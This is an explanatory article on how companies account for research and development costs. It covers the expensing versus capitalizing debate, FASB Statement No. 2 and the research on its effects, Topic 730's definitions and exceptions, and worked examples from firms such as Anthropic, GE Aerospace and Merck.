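# Research and development expense accounting and what reported R&D figures reveal

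## How research spending becomes a figure in the accounts

Research and development (R&D) is the work a company does to gain new knowledge and turn it into new or better products and processes. Companies that do a lot of R&D usually publish its yearly cost as R&D expense. Investors look to this figure for hints about future products. Many governments give tax relief for research costs, and the US government pays part of its defense suppliers' research costs. R&D expense often differs from what the company spent on research that year, because accounting rules determine which activities and costs count and in which year each cost reduces profit.

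### Statements, assets and expenses

Three financial statements matter here. The income statement covers a period, usually a year or a quarter, and runs from revenue down to profit or loss. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a single date. The cash flow statement tracks money coming in and going out.

The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares the income statement to a set of stairs in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007). Revenue is at the top. The company subtracts the cost of the goods or services it sold to get gross profit, then operating expenses to get operating profit, and then interest and tax. The guide lists the cost of researching new products under operating expenses, with marketing and administrative salaries, because a company cannot link these costs directly to the things it sold that year.

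A company's assets are what it owns. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for US companies, known as US GAAP. Its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2021) defines an asset as a "present right of an entity to an economic benefit". Roughly, a company has an expense when it uses up assets or takes on debts in the course of business.

A company must therefore decide when to charge each purchase against profit. If the benefit is gone by the end of the year, as with electricity for an office, the company expenses the cost, meaning it charges the whole amount against that year's profit. If the benefit lasts longer, the company capitalizes the cost, meaning it records an asset and charges part of the cost against profit each year. A $50,000 truck with a useful life of five years adds an expense of $10,000 a year to the income statement. Accountants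 call the yearly charge depreciation when the asset is physical and amortization when it is intangible, like a patent.

Research is hard to fit into this scheme. A year in the laboratory may lead to a drug that sells for fifteen years, or to nothing. The FASB's framework can be used to support either recording research spending as an asset or expensing it. Secret know-how can be an asset even without a legal right to it, provided the company can use or sell the knowledge and keep others from it. But paying for something does not in itself create an asset, and a company uses up its employees' services as it receives them, though the work may add value to something else. Even an item that meets the definition of an asset must pass further tests before it goes on the balance sheet. The FASB also accepts that companies expense some costs at once because the period they benefit is "indeterminable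 or not worth the effort to determine".

Since the 1970s, US rules have required companies to expense nearly all R&D immediately. The international rules (IFRS), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets and most other countries use, require companies to capitalize some development costs.

### Spending, expense and cash paid

"Spending" can mean an expense, a payment or a promise to buy something later, and accountants treat these separately. Under accrual accounting, a company records the effect of an event when it happens, whether or not money moves then. If chemists work in December and are paid in January, their pay is a December expense. If the laboratory pays in December for a year of computing, it first records an asset, then records the expense month by month as the computers run. Paying researchers partly in shares creates an expense without a cash payment. A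 signed promise to buy computing in 2030 is generally not yet an expense or a payment, however large the sum.

A company's spending commitments can be far larger than its reported expense. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its expense for compute (processing capacity) and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. People use both figures for what Anthropic "spends on compute", although the commitments are about ninety times the half-year expense.

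Profit and cash flow differed just as much in the same six months. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.748 billion, but EconoTimes lists $72.388 billion of expense from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The operating loss was only $693 million. Mowshowitz notes that cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion.

### The same research under two treatments

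A hypothetical firm has revenue of $290 million a year. Each year it spends $100 million on R&D and $140 million on everything else, all paid in cash within the year. If the firm expenses its R&D, its annual profit before tax is $50 million.

If the company instead capitalizes its R&D and amortizes each year's spending evenly over five years, with a full year's charge in the first, it charges $20 million in year one, a fifth of that year's $100 million. In year two it charges a fifth of the first year's spending plus a fifth of the second's. From year five on, each annual charge includes a fifth of that year's spending and a fifth of the spending from each of the previous four years.

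| Year | R&D spending ($m) | Charge if expensed | Charge if capitalized | Profit if expensed | Profit if capitalized | R&D asset at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 130 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 110 | 140 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 180 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

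From year five the two charges are equal, because the amortization that ends each year equals the amortization that begins. By then the capitalizing firm has reported $200 million more profit in total (80 + 60 + 40 + 20), which equals the asset on its balance sheet. The asset is spending that the firm has not yet charged as an expense. It does not measure what the research is worth, and if the projects fail, the firm has to write it off.

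After the first four years, the capitalized charge equals the average of the latest five years' spending, so it matches current spending if spending is steady and lags when spending changes. Suppose R&D has grown 10% a year and has now reached $100 million. The five-year average is about $83.4 million, so capitalizing adds $16.6 million to this year's profit, and the gap stays at about a sixth of spending for as long as the growth lasts. If R&D had instead doubled every year to reach $100 million, the charge would be under $39 million. Capitalizing therefore makes a young, fast-growing company look far more profitable but makes little difference to a mature one.

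A shrinking budget reverses the effect. If the firm in the table stops all research after year five, it records no R&D charge in year six under expensing, but under capitalization it records charges of $80 million, $60 million, $40 million and $20 million in years six through nine for research it no longer does. Both methods charge a total of $500 million over the life of the program.

The two methods converge on profit, but not on return on assets or operating cash flow. If the firm has $500 million of other assets, its $50 million profit in year six is a 10% return on assets under expensing and about 7% under capitalization, because the R&D asset adds to the total. The firm spends the same $100 million in cash each year under either method, but expensed research reduces cash flow from operations, while capitalized research normally appears as an investment, along with machinery. In every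 year, an analyst who compares two otherwise identical firms on operating cash flow alone will favor the one that capitalizes.

### Sorting costs by function and by nature

A company must decide which line of the income statement each cost goes on, and it can group costs by nature or by function. Grouping by nature sorts costs by what the company bought. FASB's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024) gives salaries, rent, utilities and depreciation as examples. Grouping by function sorts costs by what the purchase was for, such as production, selling or research, so R&D expense is a functional figure.

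The invented firm's $240 million of yearly costs, with R&D expensed, might fill a grid like this one.

| $m | Cost of sales | R&D | Selling and administration | Total by nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pay | 20 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Rented computing | 50 | 30 | 5 | 85 |
| Other purchases | 10 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Total by function | 80 | 100 | 60 | 240 |

The right-hand column comes almost directly from payroll and invoices, but filling in the bottom row requires judging what each person and machine was doing. Suppose the firm's managers conclude that $10 million of the computing in cost of sales was used to test new products. R&D rises to $110 million, cost of sales falls to $70 million, and gross profit rises from $210 million to $220 million, even though the firm's activities haven't changed. Total profit is still $50 million.

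Accounting firms acknowledge that assigning costs to research takes judgment. Forvis Mazars' *Details on FASBs New Public Company Expense Disclosures* calls the purpose of an expense subjective and gives the example of employee pay, a single natural cost that may belong to manufacturing, selling or research. BDO's *Presenting operating expenses under IFRS 18 by nature, by function, or both?* says that when a large group of shared assets loses value, splitting the loss between research and administration may be arbitrary. IFRS Community's *Presentation and Disclosure of Operating Expenses (IFRS 18)* reports that the IASB considered defining "functions" while drafting IFRS 18, the new international standard on the layout of the income statement. It decided against this partly because it thought the idea was well understood and partly because a definition was hard to write. The standard lets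 companies present operating expenses by nature, by function or in a mixture, whichever gives the most useful summary. BDO's *More disclosure when presenting operating expenses by function under IFRS 18* lists R&D among the functional lines.

Each grouping provides information that the other leaves out. Users of accounts told the FASB and the IASB that functional lines help them follow trends in profit margins, but that each line combines costs that respond to different forces, such as labor and raw materials, which makes it less useful for forecasting. A line grouped by nature combines spending for different purposes. An example is Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense, which reached $18.808 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra, an investor research site, points out that this total includes spending beyond serving customers' requests, so nobody can calculate a gross margin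 from it. For the same reason, the line alone does not show how much compute went into research.

### Three rulebooks, three sets of checkers

Besides preparing the shareholder accounts discussed so far, a company calculates its research costs again for its tax return and, if it sells to the government under contracts that reimburse costs, a third time for those contracts. The rules described below are those of the United States.

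| Figure | Who sets the rules | Who checks it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D expense in shareholder accounts | The FASB; the SEC adds requirements for companies that file with it | An independent auditor; SEC staff review filings | Anyone, if the company is public |
| Research costs on the tax return | Congress, with regulations from the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | IRS examiners, and the courts in a dispute | The tax authorities |
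| Research charged to defense contracts | The Federal Acquisition Regulation and the Cost Accounting Standards Board | The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which advises the government's contracting officers | The government as customer |

Shareholder reporting rules help investors judge a company, tax rules raise revenue and reward activities that Congress favors, and government contract rules limit what taxpayers pay suppliers. These rules define research differently and count the spending at different times, so a company can correctly report three different research totals for the same year.

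The checks also differ. An auditor gives an opinion on the shareholder accounts as a whole and does not single out the R&D line. The profession's rules bar an auditor from declaring that accounts follow US GAAP if they depart materially from the FASB's standards, except in unusual cases where compliance would mislead. But a misjudged split between R&D and cost of sales leaves total profit unchanged. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus. The agency can still ask for more disclosure, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) urge in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. An IRS examiner or a contract auditor, by contrast, may go through research costs project by project, because a tax bill or a reimbursement depends on them.

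Outsiders now ask AI developers what share of their money, staff and compute goes to making their systems safe. Neither US GAAP nor IFRS has a category for such work. R&D expense is the nearest existing model, because it also groups costs by purpose and because the same researchers and chips may serve several purposes in a week. There is also half a century of R&D accounting rules and of evidence on how companies apply them. The layout of AI companies' accounts is not yet settled, and Strauss and O'Reilly expect Anthropic's filing to set a precedent for the other laboratories preparing to go public.

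## The 1974 US rule that research and development be expensed at once

In October 1974, the FASB issued Statement No. 2, *Accounting for Research and Development Costs*, which requires companies to expense R&D costs as they incur them and disclose the total for each period. Until then, managers could choose between expensing these costs and capitalizing them, which accountants at the time called deferral.

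### Practice before 1974

Accountants had argued about "experimental expense" since the early 1900s. Gellein and Newman (1973), in *Accounting for research and development expenditures*, trace the argument to a 1909 textbook by Henry Rand Hatfield. Hatfield saw a case for treating the salary of an inventor on staff as the cost of an asset, like the price of a patent bought from an outside inventor. William Paton and Russell Stevenson were more cautious, advising companies in 1917 to expense experiments and revise the accounts later if the work succeeded.

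Official guidance allowed companies to capitalize research and development costs. In 1917 the Federal Reserve Board tentatively endorsed balance-sheet instructions that let companies carry forward experimental costs if the auditor was satisfied that this was proper. A 1936 bulletin from the accountants' professional institute added only that companies should write such costs off over a reasonable period.

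Many manufacturers separated routine research from the development of new products. A speaker at a 1922 conference of cost accountants said his company expensed research and preliminary experiments but recorded other development costs as an asset. Norman Clark surveyed practice in 1934 and found that companies "quite generally" capitalized work on new products. The companies usually charged fundamental research to administration or deducted it directly from accumulated profits.

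US industry still spent little on R&D in 1938, about $290 million by one rough estimate. As research budgets grew, expensing became the usual practice. Companies that capitalized R&D had great latitude and could spread the cost over as long as forty years, according to Nix (1977) in *An Empirical Study of the Relationship Between Financial Accounting Measurements and Research*.

Gellein and Newman drew on a survey of 400 companies: the 300 with the largest research budgets and 100 younger, research-oriented ones. Of these, 245 replied. Companies disagreed about what R&D was as well as when to charge it to expense. Some counted work as R&D that others counted as production or selling costs, and many disclosed no R&D figure. An investor therefore could not compare even two companies that both expensed their research.

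### From the 1973 study to the final rule

Gellein and Newman, partners in the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, wrote their study for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The FASB was about to replace the institute's rule-making board, so the study went to the FASB as background.

They began with the matching principle, under which a company charges a cost in the same period as the revenue it helps to earn. They classed research as a "business-preserving" cost, because managers choose to spend on it to keep the company profitable in the long run and it has little to do with this year's sales. In theory, then, companies should capitalize research and charge it against later revenue.

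In practice nobody can say which later years benefit from a continuing research program, so Gellein and Newman recommended expensing its costs. They admitted this was arbitrary but thought the alternatives were just as arbitrary and much harder to apply uniformly.

For large development projects they recommended the opposite, because such projects are more likely to succeed and have a closer link to expected revenue. A company would capitalize a project's costs if it met eight conditions:

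1. The project is significant and well defined.
2. The board of directors has formally approved it.
3. The company has determined and documented that the product or process is technically feasible.
4. The company can show a reasonable probability of keeping to its schedule for development, production and sale.
5. It has reasonable estimates of how much revenue the project could bring in, and when.
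6. It capitalizes only costs incurred after management approved the project.
7. It can reasonably assign those costs to specific future periods or contracts.
8. It reviews the project periodically and writes off any cost that the expected revenue will not cover.

The FASB took up the subject in 1973 and published a discussion memorandum on R&D "and similar costs" at the end of December. Companies, auditors and securities analysts sent written comments and spoke at a public hearing in March 1974. The Board published a draft standard in June and, after another round of letters, issued the final text in October. The final standard required companies to expense all R&D at once. It no longer covered "similar costs" or used the institute's distinction between continuing research and large projects.

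The rule took effect for financial years beginning in 1975 and applied retroactively. A company with capitalized R&D on its balance sheet had to remove that asset and reduce shareholders' equity, as though it had expensed the research from the start.

### The Board's reasons

The Board explained its reasoning in an appendix called the Basis for Conclusions. According to Sinning's doctoral dissertation on Statement No. 2, the Board based its argument on the high uncertainty about the future benefits of individual projects.

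The Board cited *Management of New Products*, a 1968 study of several industries by the consulting firm Booz, Allen & Hamilton, as evidence of uncertainty. On average, fewer than 2% of new product ideas and fewer than 15% of product development projects succeeded commercially. Estimates of the failure rate for new products that reached the market ranged from 30% to 90%, depending on the definition of failure.

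The Board also argued that nobody had shown a direct link between research spending and later revenue, even with hindsight. It cited three studies of research-intensive industries, by Orace Johnson (1967), Maurice Newman (1968) and Alex Milburn (1971), which had generally found no significant correlation between a company's R&D and its subsequent sales, earnings or market share. Newman also co-wrote the 1973 study.

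The Board also held that a company should record a resource as an asset only if it can identify and objectively measure the resource's future benefits when it acquires or develops it. A manager may foresee benefits from a research project but usually cannot measure them with reasonable certainty, and the amount spent is a poor guide to them.

Under the accounting principles of the time, a company expensed a cost at once if it could not tie the cost to a particular sale, as it could a salesman's commission, or to a period of benefit. The Board put R&D in this group.

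The Board's final reason concerned investors, who want to predict their returns and how much those returns may vary. Analysts and other professional investors had told the Board that capitalized R&D did not help them judge a company's earning potential, because costs were so loosely linked to benefits.

### The alternatives the Board rejected

One option was to capitalize all research and development costs. Its supporters reasoned that a company's research program as a whole will probably pay off, even if most projects fail. The Board replied that accountants assess future benefits by individual project or transaction, not for a company's whole budget. A program also mixes projects at different stages, so the company would have no sensible period over which to amortize the total.

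The Board also considered selective capitalization, as Gellein and Newman had proposed. Possible conditions for capitalizing included whether the company had defined the product, whether the product was technically feasible, whether it would sell, and whether management had committed itself to the project. All of these required a good deal of judgment. The Board concluded that no set of conditions would achieve comparability among companies, the main benefit that supporters claimed for selective capitalization.

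The last option was to hold research costs in a special category, neither asset nor expense, until their value became clear. Companies could have shown the balance below their assets or as a deduction from shareholders' equity. The Board objected that this would change the nature of the basic financial statements and complicate the ratios analysts calculate from them.

### How well the reasoning holds

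In the *Journal of Accountancy* in 1975, Harold Bierman and Roland Dukes attacked the argument that research and development should be expensed because its benefits are uncertain. They pointed out that a company with many risky projects can be fairly sure that some will succeed. If each project has a 15% chance and the outcomes are independent, a company with 20 projects has a 96% chance of at least one success, and a company with 200 can expect about 30, give or take five. The Board's success rates therefore do not show that a large research program lacks future benefits. Difficulty of measurement is a better ground for the Board's conclusion, because the success rates do show that it is hard to say which spending produced the benefits, and one success may be worth a hundred times another.

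The three correlation studies are weak support for the rule. Research can take from two to fifteen years to pay off, so a study that looks for higher sales after a fixed interval may miss the effect. Many companies also set their research budgets as a share of sales, which makes it hard to tell whether research raises sales or sales raise research spending. Newman evidently did not think his result ruled out capitalization, since five years later he recommended it for large development projects. Researchers with more data have since linked R&D to later profits.

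The measurement test was also stricter than the one companies apply to ordinary assets. A company records a new factory at cost even though nobody can objectively measure the revenue it will bring in. But if the product fails, the company can sell the factory or make something else in it, while the records of a failed drug trial may be worthless. The Board accounted for this difference by exempting items with an alternative future use from immediate expensing.

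The Board's case against selective capitalization seems stronger, because managers who want a project to continue would judge its feasibility, schedule and revenue. But in 1985 the Board made an exception for companies that sell software, and required them to capitalize development costs once a product is technologically feasible. It had rejected this kind of condition for R&D in general.

Investors still give the Board much the same advice as in 1974. FASB's *Recognition of Intangibles* (2024), a staff paper inviting public comment, reports that during a recent project on software costs, investors generally did not want companies to capitalize much more, because capitalization makes it harder to put different companies' earnings on a common basis. An analyst can use a disclosed R&D expense to estimate an asset without relying on management's judgment about which projects will succeed, but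 loses any information that judgment contains.

Nix raises a different objection, that expensing gives a manager who is short of profit a stronger reason to cut research than capitalizing does. Suppose a company cuts its research budget by $10 million. If it expenses R&D, this year's profit before tax rises by the full $10 million. If it capitalizes R&D and amortizes it over five years, with a full year's charge in the first year, profit rises by only $2 million.

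### Whether companies cut their research

Statement No. 2 gave economists something close to an experiment, because some companies had to change their accounting while others already complied. The change did not affect a company's cash or its tax bill, which followed separate rules, but it could affect decisions through contracts and reputation. Suppose a small company has $8 million of debt and $10 million of equity, $4 million of which is capitalized R&D. Its lender forbids it to owe more than its equity. The new rule cuts its equity to $6 million and puts it in breach of the loan, though its business has not changed. Managers may also have feared that investors or banks would take lower reported profits at face value.

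Bertrand Horwitz and Richard Kolodny studied the companies where such pressure should be greatest. *The Economic Effects of Involuntary Uniformity in the Financial Reporting of R&D Expenditures* (1980) matched about forty small high-technology companies that had been capitalizing R&D, all traded outside the main exchanges, with similar companies that had been expensing it. It compared the two groups' R&D spending before and after the rule. Spending fell at the companies that had to switch, relative to the others, and Horwitz and Kolodny attributed the fall to Statement No. 2.

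John Elliott, Gordon Richardson, Thomas Dyckman and Roland Dukes repeated and extended the work in *The Impact of SFAS No. 2 on Firm Expenditures on Research and Development* (1984). They too found a relative decline in research spending among companies that had been capitalizing. But those companies had also been doing worse financially, and a company in trouble is likely to cut research whatever the accounting rule. Matching on size and industry does not remove this problem, because weak companies had more reason to choose capitalization.

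Larger companies had less to change. Nix began with 400 large corporations that had supplied financial reports and kept the 182 that disclosed significant R&D of their own. Only 21 of these reported switching from capitalizing to expensing because of Statement No. 2. He used correlation, covariance tests and multiple regression to compare their R&D with sales, profit and cash flow. Some results suggested an effect, but he concluded that none were statistically sound enough to infer one.

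Nix's test was unlikely to settle the matter because it covered only 21 companies, and the figures he tabulates run from 1972 through 1974, before the rule became compulsory in 1975. He still urged the FASB to reconsider, mainly because other research had persuaded him that managers consider short-term profit when they set R&D budgets.

If investors had expected the rule to harm companies that capitalized R&D, those companies' shares should have fallen as the FASB made its intentions known. Robert Vigeland tested this in *The Market Reaction to Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 2* (1981) by comparing their returns with those of similar companies that already expensed R&D. He found no significant difference. Investors may already have been adjusting for the accounting, or may have thought any effect on research too small to matter. The result provides little evidence about the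 small companies in Horwitz and Kolodny's sample, whose shares traded less and attracted fewer analysts.

The rule probably did not reduce total US industrial research by much, since most large companies were already expensing its costs. It may have reduced research at some small technology companies that had relied on capitalization, but these studies cannot separate the rule's effect from that of the companies' existing financial weakness.

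### Exceptions in force today

The rule is now Topic 730 of the FASB's codified standards, and companies still expense nearly all the R&D they do themselves. The main exceptions are for things a company buys.

If a company buys equipment, materials or a patent for research and could also use it for something else, such as a microscope that will serve several projects, it capitalizes the cost. The yearly depreciation then counts as R&D expense, so part of the reported figure may reflect purchases from years ago. If the item is useful for only one project, the company expenses the full price at once. Two laboratories that spend the same amount on equipment can therefore report different R&D expense, depending on whether the equipment has other uses.

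The accounting for unfinished research that a company buys, known as in-process R&D, depends on the form of the deal. Under the rules FASB staff describe, a company that buys a whole business records its in-process R&D as an asset at fair value, roughly the price it would fetch in a sale. The company keeps the asset on its balance sheet until the project ends, writing it down if it loses value. A company that buys only the project expenses the price immediately, unless the project has an alternative future use.

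Suppose two drug companies each acquire the same unfinished medicine, worth $200 million, and each then spends $50 million on trials.

| $m | Buys the medicine alone | Buys a business that owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Expense at purchase | 200 | 0 |
| Asset after purchase | 0 | 200 |
| Expense for later trials | 50 | 50 |
| Total expense before the outcome is known | 250 | 50 |
| If the project then fails | No further charge | Writes off 200 |
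| If it succeeds | No further charge | Amortizes 200 over the medicine's useful life |

Both companies expense the later trials, because the exception covers only the research they bought. The second company's asset therefore includes the seller's research but none of its own. The accounting can depend on whether the target counts as a business. When nearly all of a target's value lies in a single medicine, US rules generally treat the deal as a purchase of assets rather than a business, even if the buyer acquires the whole company.

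The exception for acquired businesses dates from 2007. In 1975 the FASB had told companies to expense in-process R&D in those deals too, and it reversed this as part of a joint overhaul of acquisition accounting with the IASB. In a 2006 memo published by the IASB, staff working on the overhaul asked both boards to confirm the plan to record acquired research as an asset. They also asked the FASB how to account for later spending on the same projects.

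Hatfield's 1909 comparison still applies. A company that pays inventors records an expense, while a company that buys a business for its inventions records an asset. Many investors have told the FASB that this difference makes it harder to compare companies that grow through their own research with those that grow by acquisition.

Some other costs fall outside the general rule. Software and oil and gas exploration have their own standards, and research that a company performs for a customer under contract follows the rules for contracts.

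### The FASB's work in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 staff paper reopened most of these issues. Staff asked whether the definition of R&D still works, whether companies should treat development differently from research, and whether the same rule should apply to intangible assets however a company obtains them. A single rule could require companies to expense acquired research too, extend the tests for acquired assets to a company's own work, or set new tests for all intangible assets.

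The paper drew 43 letters. FASB's *Accounting for and Disclosure of Intangibles* (2025), slides for a joint meeting with the IASB, reports minimal support for a project to put more internally developed intangibles on balance sheets. Most respondents were content with the definition of R&D and reported no major trouble applying the rules. Respondents disagreed about development costs. The most popular form of alignment was a common rule for acquired intangibles only, though respondents differed on which rule. Investors wanted to keep expensing and to see R&D broken down in more detail.

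The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, recommended starting with disclosure. Companies would report the types and costs of their intangibles and the measures managers use to value them. Once investors had seen that information, the Board could return to the question of whether intangibles belong on the balance sheet. The Board had shown little interest in a general solution even before the paper. In Thomson Reuters' *Intangibles too broad to tackle holistically, targeted disclosures possible, FASB signals*, board member Fred Cannon calls a broad project unachievable because intangibles are so diverse, ranging from films to human capital.

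On May 13, 2026, the Board discussed the definition of R&D, the scope of the R&D standard and its disclosure requirements. Accounts of the outcome differ. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reports that the Board voted against adding an R&D project to its technical agenda, the list of standards it is actively working on. Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) reports that the Board made no decisions on intangibles and gave its staff suggestions for further research. In both accounts, the expensing rule remains in force and the staff's research continues.

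On July 8, the Board discussed four possible responses to complaints about the difference in accounting between buying assets and buying a business, but chose none of them (Deloitte, *FASB Holds July 8 Meeting*, 2026). It also declined to take up a project on the definition of a business, so the two drug companies in the example would still report different expenses.

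## Which activities and costs count as research and development

To calculate R&D expense under Topic 730, a company decides which of its activities are research or development and adds up their costs. It must also decide how to treat research that customers or investors pay for.

### The two definitions

Topic 730 defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that the company hopes will help create a new product, service or process, or significantly improve an existing one. Development turns research findings or other knowledge into a plan or design for a new or improved product or process, whether the company intends to sell the result or use it itself. Development includes designing and testing alternatives, building prototypes and running pilot plants.

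Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work. A chemist who runs a test to compare two possible formulas for a paint is doing development, but if she runs the same test to check a batch before it ships, she is doing quality control.

Neither accounting definition requires the outcome to be in doubt. *Research and development* (2025), the accounting firm KPMG's handbook on Topic 730, gives the example of a company developing a generic version of a drug that others have sold for years. The chemistry is known to work, but the project counts as R&D because the company has never made the drug and has no approval to sell it. By contrast, the Frascati Manual, the international guide to R&D statistics, counts only work that is novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation by the US statistics agency NCSES,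 sets the accounting and Frascati definitions side by side.

Under US GAAP, companies expense both research and development, so the line between the two does not affect the reported total. The line between R&D and other activities matters more, and it depends partly on the word "significant". Topic 730 excludes routine changes to existing products and production lines, even when they are improvements, but sets no threshold for when an improvement becomes significant.

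Topic 730 also excludes some work because of the part of the business it serves. Market research is excluded because it is a selling cost. A new process for selling or administration, such as an airline's reservation system, is also excluded. A mining company's search for ore is not R&D, but its work on a new drilling technique can be.

### Activities inside and outside the definition

The standard lists ten activities that typically count as R&D and nine that typically do not. Many of them form pairs.

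| Typically R&D | Typically not R&D |
|---|---|
| Testing to find or evaluate possible products | Routine testing during commercial production |
| Engineering that makes a design ready for manufacture | Engineering follow-through early in commercial production |
| Changing the formula or design of a product | Seasonal design changes and routine refinement of existing products |
| Designing tools and molds that involve new technology | Routine design of tools and molds |
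| Building and running a pilot plant too small for economic production | Building, moving or starting up other facilities, unless they serve a single research project |
| Building and testing prototypes | Adapting an existing capability to one customer's needs |

Research and development includes laboratory research, looking for uses for new findings, designing possible products and making research tools. It does not include troubleshooting when production breaks down or legal work on patents.

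In most of these pairs, the dividing line is the start of commercial production. For drugs it is usually regulatory approval, but companies often continue to study a drug after approval. KPMG advises treating such a study as R&D if it could lead to a further approval, and as a selling or administrative cost if it only keeps the company in compliance or refines the existing product. The two kinds of study may look much the same, and telling them apart can take significant judgment, according to the handbook.

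The lists of included and excluded activities have barely changed in half a century. An archived edition of *Definitions of Research and Development* quotes the original 1974 text, which has the same nine exclusions and all but one of today's inclusions. The examples, such as jigs, molds and dies, come from manufacturing, so a company that sells a service has to reason by analogy about what counts as a prototype or as the start of production.

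### The five kinds of cost

Once a company has identified its R&D activities, it assigns five kinds of cost to them.

**Materials, equipment and facilities.** A company capitalizes R&D equipment only if the equipment has an alternative future use. A later research project can count as an alternative use if the company can already identify the project but has not begun it, and if the equipment can be used there without further development. KPMG presumes that purchased equipment has such a use unless the company expects to need it only for a project already under way. The cost of a factory for making a drug that still awaits approval is not an R&D cost, because the company will use the factory for production.

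A company counts all pay and related costs of people engaged in R&D as R&D costs, and expenses them no matter how close the product is to launch.

The same test applies to intangibles bought from others, such as patents and licenses, but without the presumption of another use. In one of KPMG's examples, a company licenses a drug compound for three research projects and must expense the price because all three have already begun, so none counts as a future use. In another, a company can capitalize the cost of licensing a library of molecules because it will use the library to screen drug candidates in planned projects as well as current ones.

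**Contract services.** A company that hires contractors to do its research counts the cost as R&D when they do the work, whatever the payment schedule. If it pays only at the end, it has to estimate the expense along the way, so even a correctly prepared R&D figure can contain estimates. For a clinical trial, the company estimates the work done for each patient at each site, often from reports that arrive late.

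R&D includes a "reasonable allocation" of indirect costs, such as shared rent and power, but excludes general and administrative costs unless they are clearly related to research. The company chooses how to allocate the shared costs.

### Research that others pay for

When a customer hires a company to do research, the cost is part of fulfilling the contract, and the company generally excludes it from R&D expense. The company still includes the cost of work it did before the contract existed.

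GE Aerospace's *2026 sustainability report* (2026) puts the engine maker's investment in R&D at about $3 billion for 2025. Medici List, a website that summarizes company filings, gives a total of $2.989 billion, of which the company funded $1.580 billion and its customers and partners $1.409 billion. Although the full amount went to research, Topic 730 covers research that a company funds itself, so an investor comparing GE Aerospace's R&D expense with another company's should use the $1.580 billion figure.

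A company doing research for the US government subtracts the government's money from its own R&D expense if the contract meets six conditions. Three of them are that the company promises only its best efforts, keeps the rights to the results, and agrees with the government from the outset that the work will cost more than the government pays.

Investors also fund research, typically in exchange for a share of later sales. The accounting depends on who bears the loss if the research fails. If the company must repay the investor whatever happens, or probably will, the money is a loan, so the company reports the full cost of the research as R&D expense and anything it repays beyond the original sum as interest. If the investor gets its money back only when the research succeeds, the company is in effect doing research for the investor.

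KPMG illustrates the difference with a company that has six drugs in mid-stage trials. An investor provides $100 million and will receive $150 million when regulators approve the first of the six. The company puts the chance of at least one approval above 90%, so the investor bears little risk and the money is a loan. If the six outcomes are independent, a 32% chance of approval for each drug is enough to reach 90%. In 1974 the FASB declined to assess research programs as a whole when deciding whether research was an asset, but here whether the company has a debt depends on the combined odds for all six drugs.

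When the risk passes to the investor and no other standard specifies how to present the investor's money, KPMG has seen companies report it as revenue, as other income or as a reduction in R&D expense. KPMG considers any of these potentially appropriate. A company that spends $100 million on a project and receives $40 million from an investor could therefore report R&D expense of either $100 million or $60 million.

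The drug company Merck (2025) announced that Blackstone Life Sciences, an investment firm, would pay $700 million toward the 2026 cost of developing a cancer drug. Blackstone receives royalties only if US regulators approve the drug for a particular type of breast cancer, and Merck keeps control of the work. The funding reduced Merck's R&D costs by $200 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Merck Q1 2026 Sales Reach $16.3B* (2026). This reduction does not mean that Merck cut research, because Blackstone paid that part of the cost.

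### What a company must disclose

Topic 730 requires a company to disclose the total R&D costs it charged to expense in each period for which it presents an income statement. The total may appear as a line in that statement or in a note. The company does not have to list its projects, explain their purpose, or divide the total between research and development or among the five kinds of cost.

A company that buys unfinished research and expenses it immediately must disclose the amount and the income statement line that includes it. A company that does research for others under a funding arrangement must describe the main terms and report what it earned and spent under the arrangement. Companies that file with the SEC must also explain significant changes in R&D expense, and SEC staff often ask for more detailed breakdowns.

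A company's reported R&D expense can rise much faster than its research activity. Merck (2026) reported R&D expense of $12.592 billion for the first quarter, more than triple the $3.621 billion of a year earlier. American Pharmaceutical Review attributes the rise mainly to a charge for acquiring another drug company, Cidara. Higher spending on trials also added to the total, while funding from Blackstone reduced it.

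### Sorting one company's costs

The US rule removes the need to judge which projects will succeed, but someone still has to decide which costs belong to R&D. Textbooks sometimes overstate the rule's simplicity by presenting it as purely mechanical. One chapter, *Accounting for Research and Development*, says it eliminates "the need for any judgment by the accountant".

Suppose two accountants sort the same ten costs at an industrial sensor maker with $400 million in revenue. One reads the definition of research and development narrowly and the other reads it broadly.

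| Cost | Spent this year ($m) | R&D expense, narrow reading ($m) | R&D expense, broad reading ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff searching for a better sensing material | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Prototypes of a new model | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tests of the prototypes by an outside laboratory | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test equipment with a five-year life, usable on later projects | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Routine tests of sensors before shipment | 6 | 0 | 0 |
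| Lawyers for patent applications | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Design work that a carmaker pays for and will own | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineering during the new model's first production runs | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| A redesign that makes an existing sensor 10% more accurate | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Rent, power and computer systems for the whole company | 20 | 5 | 8 |
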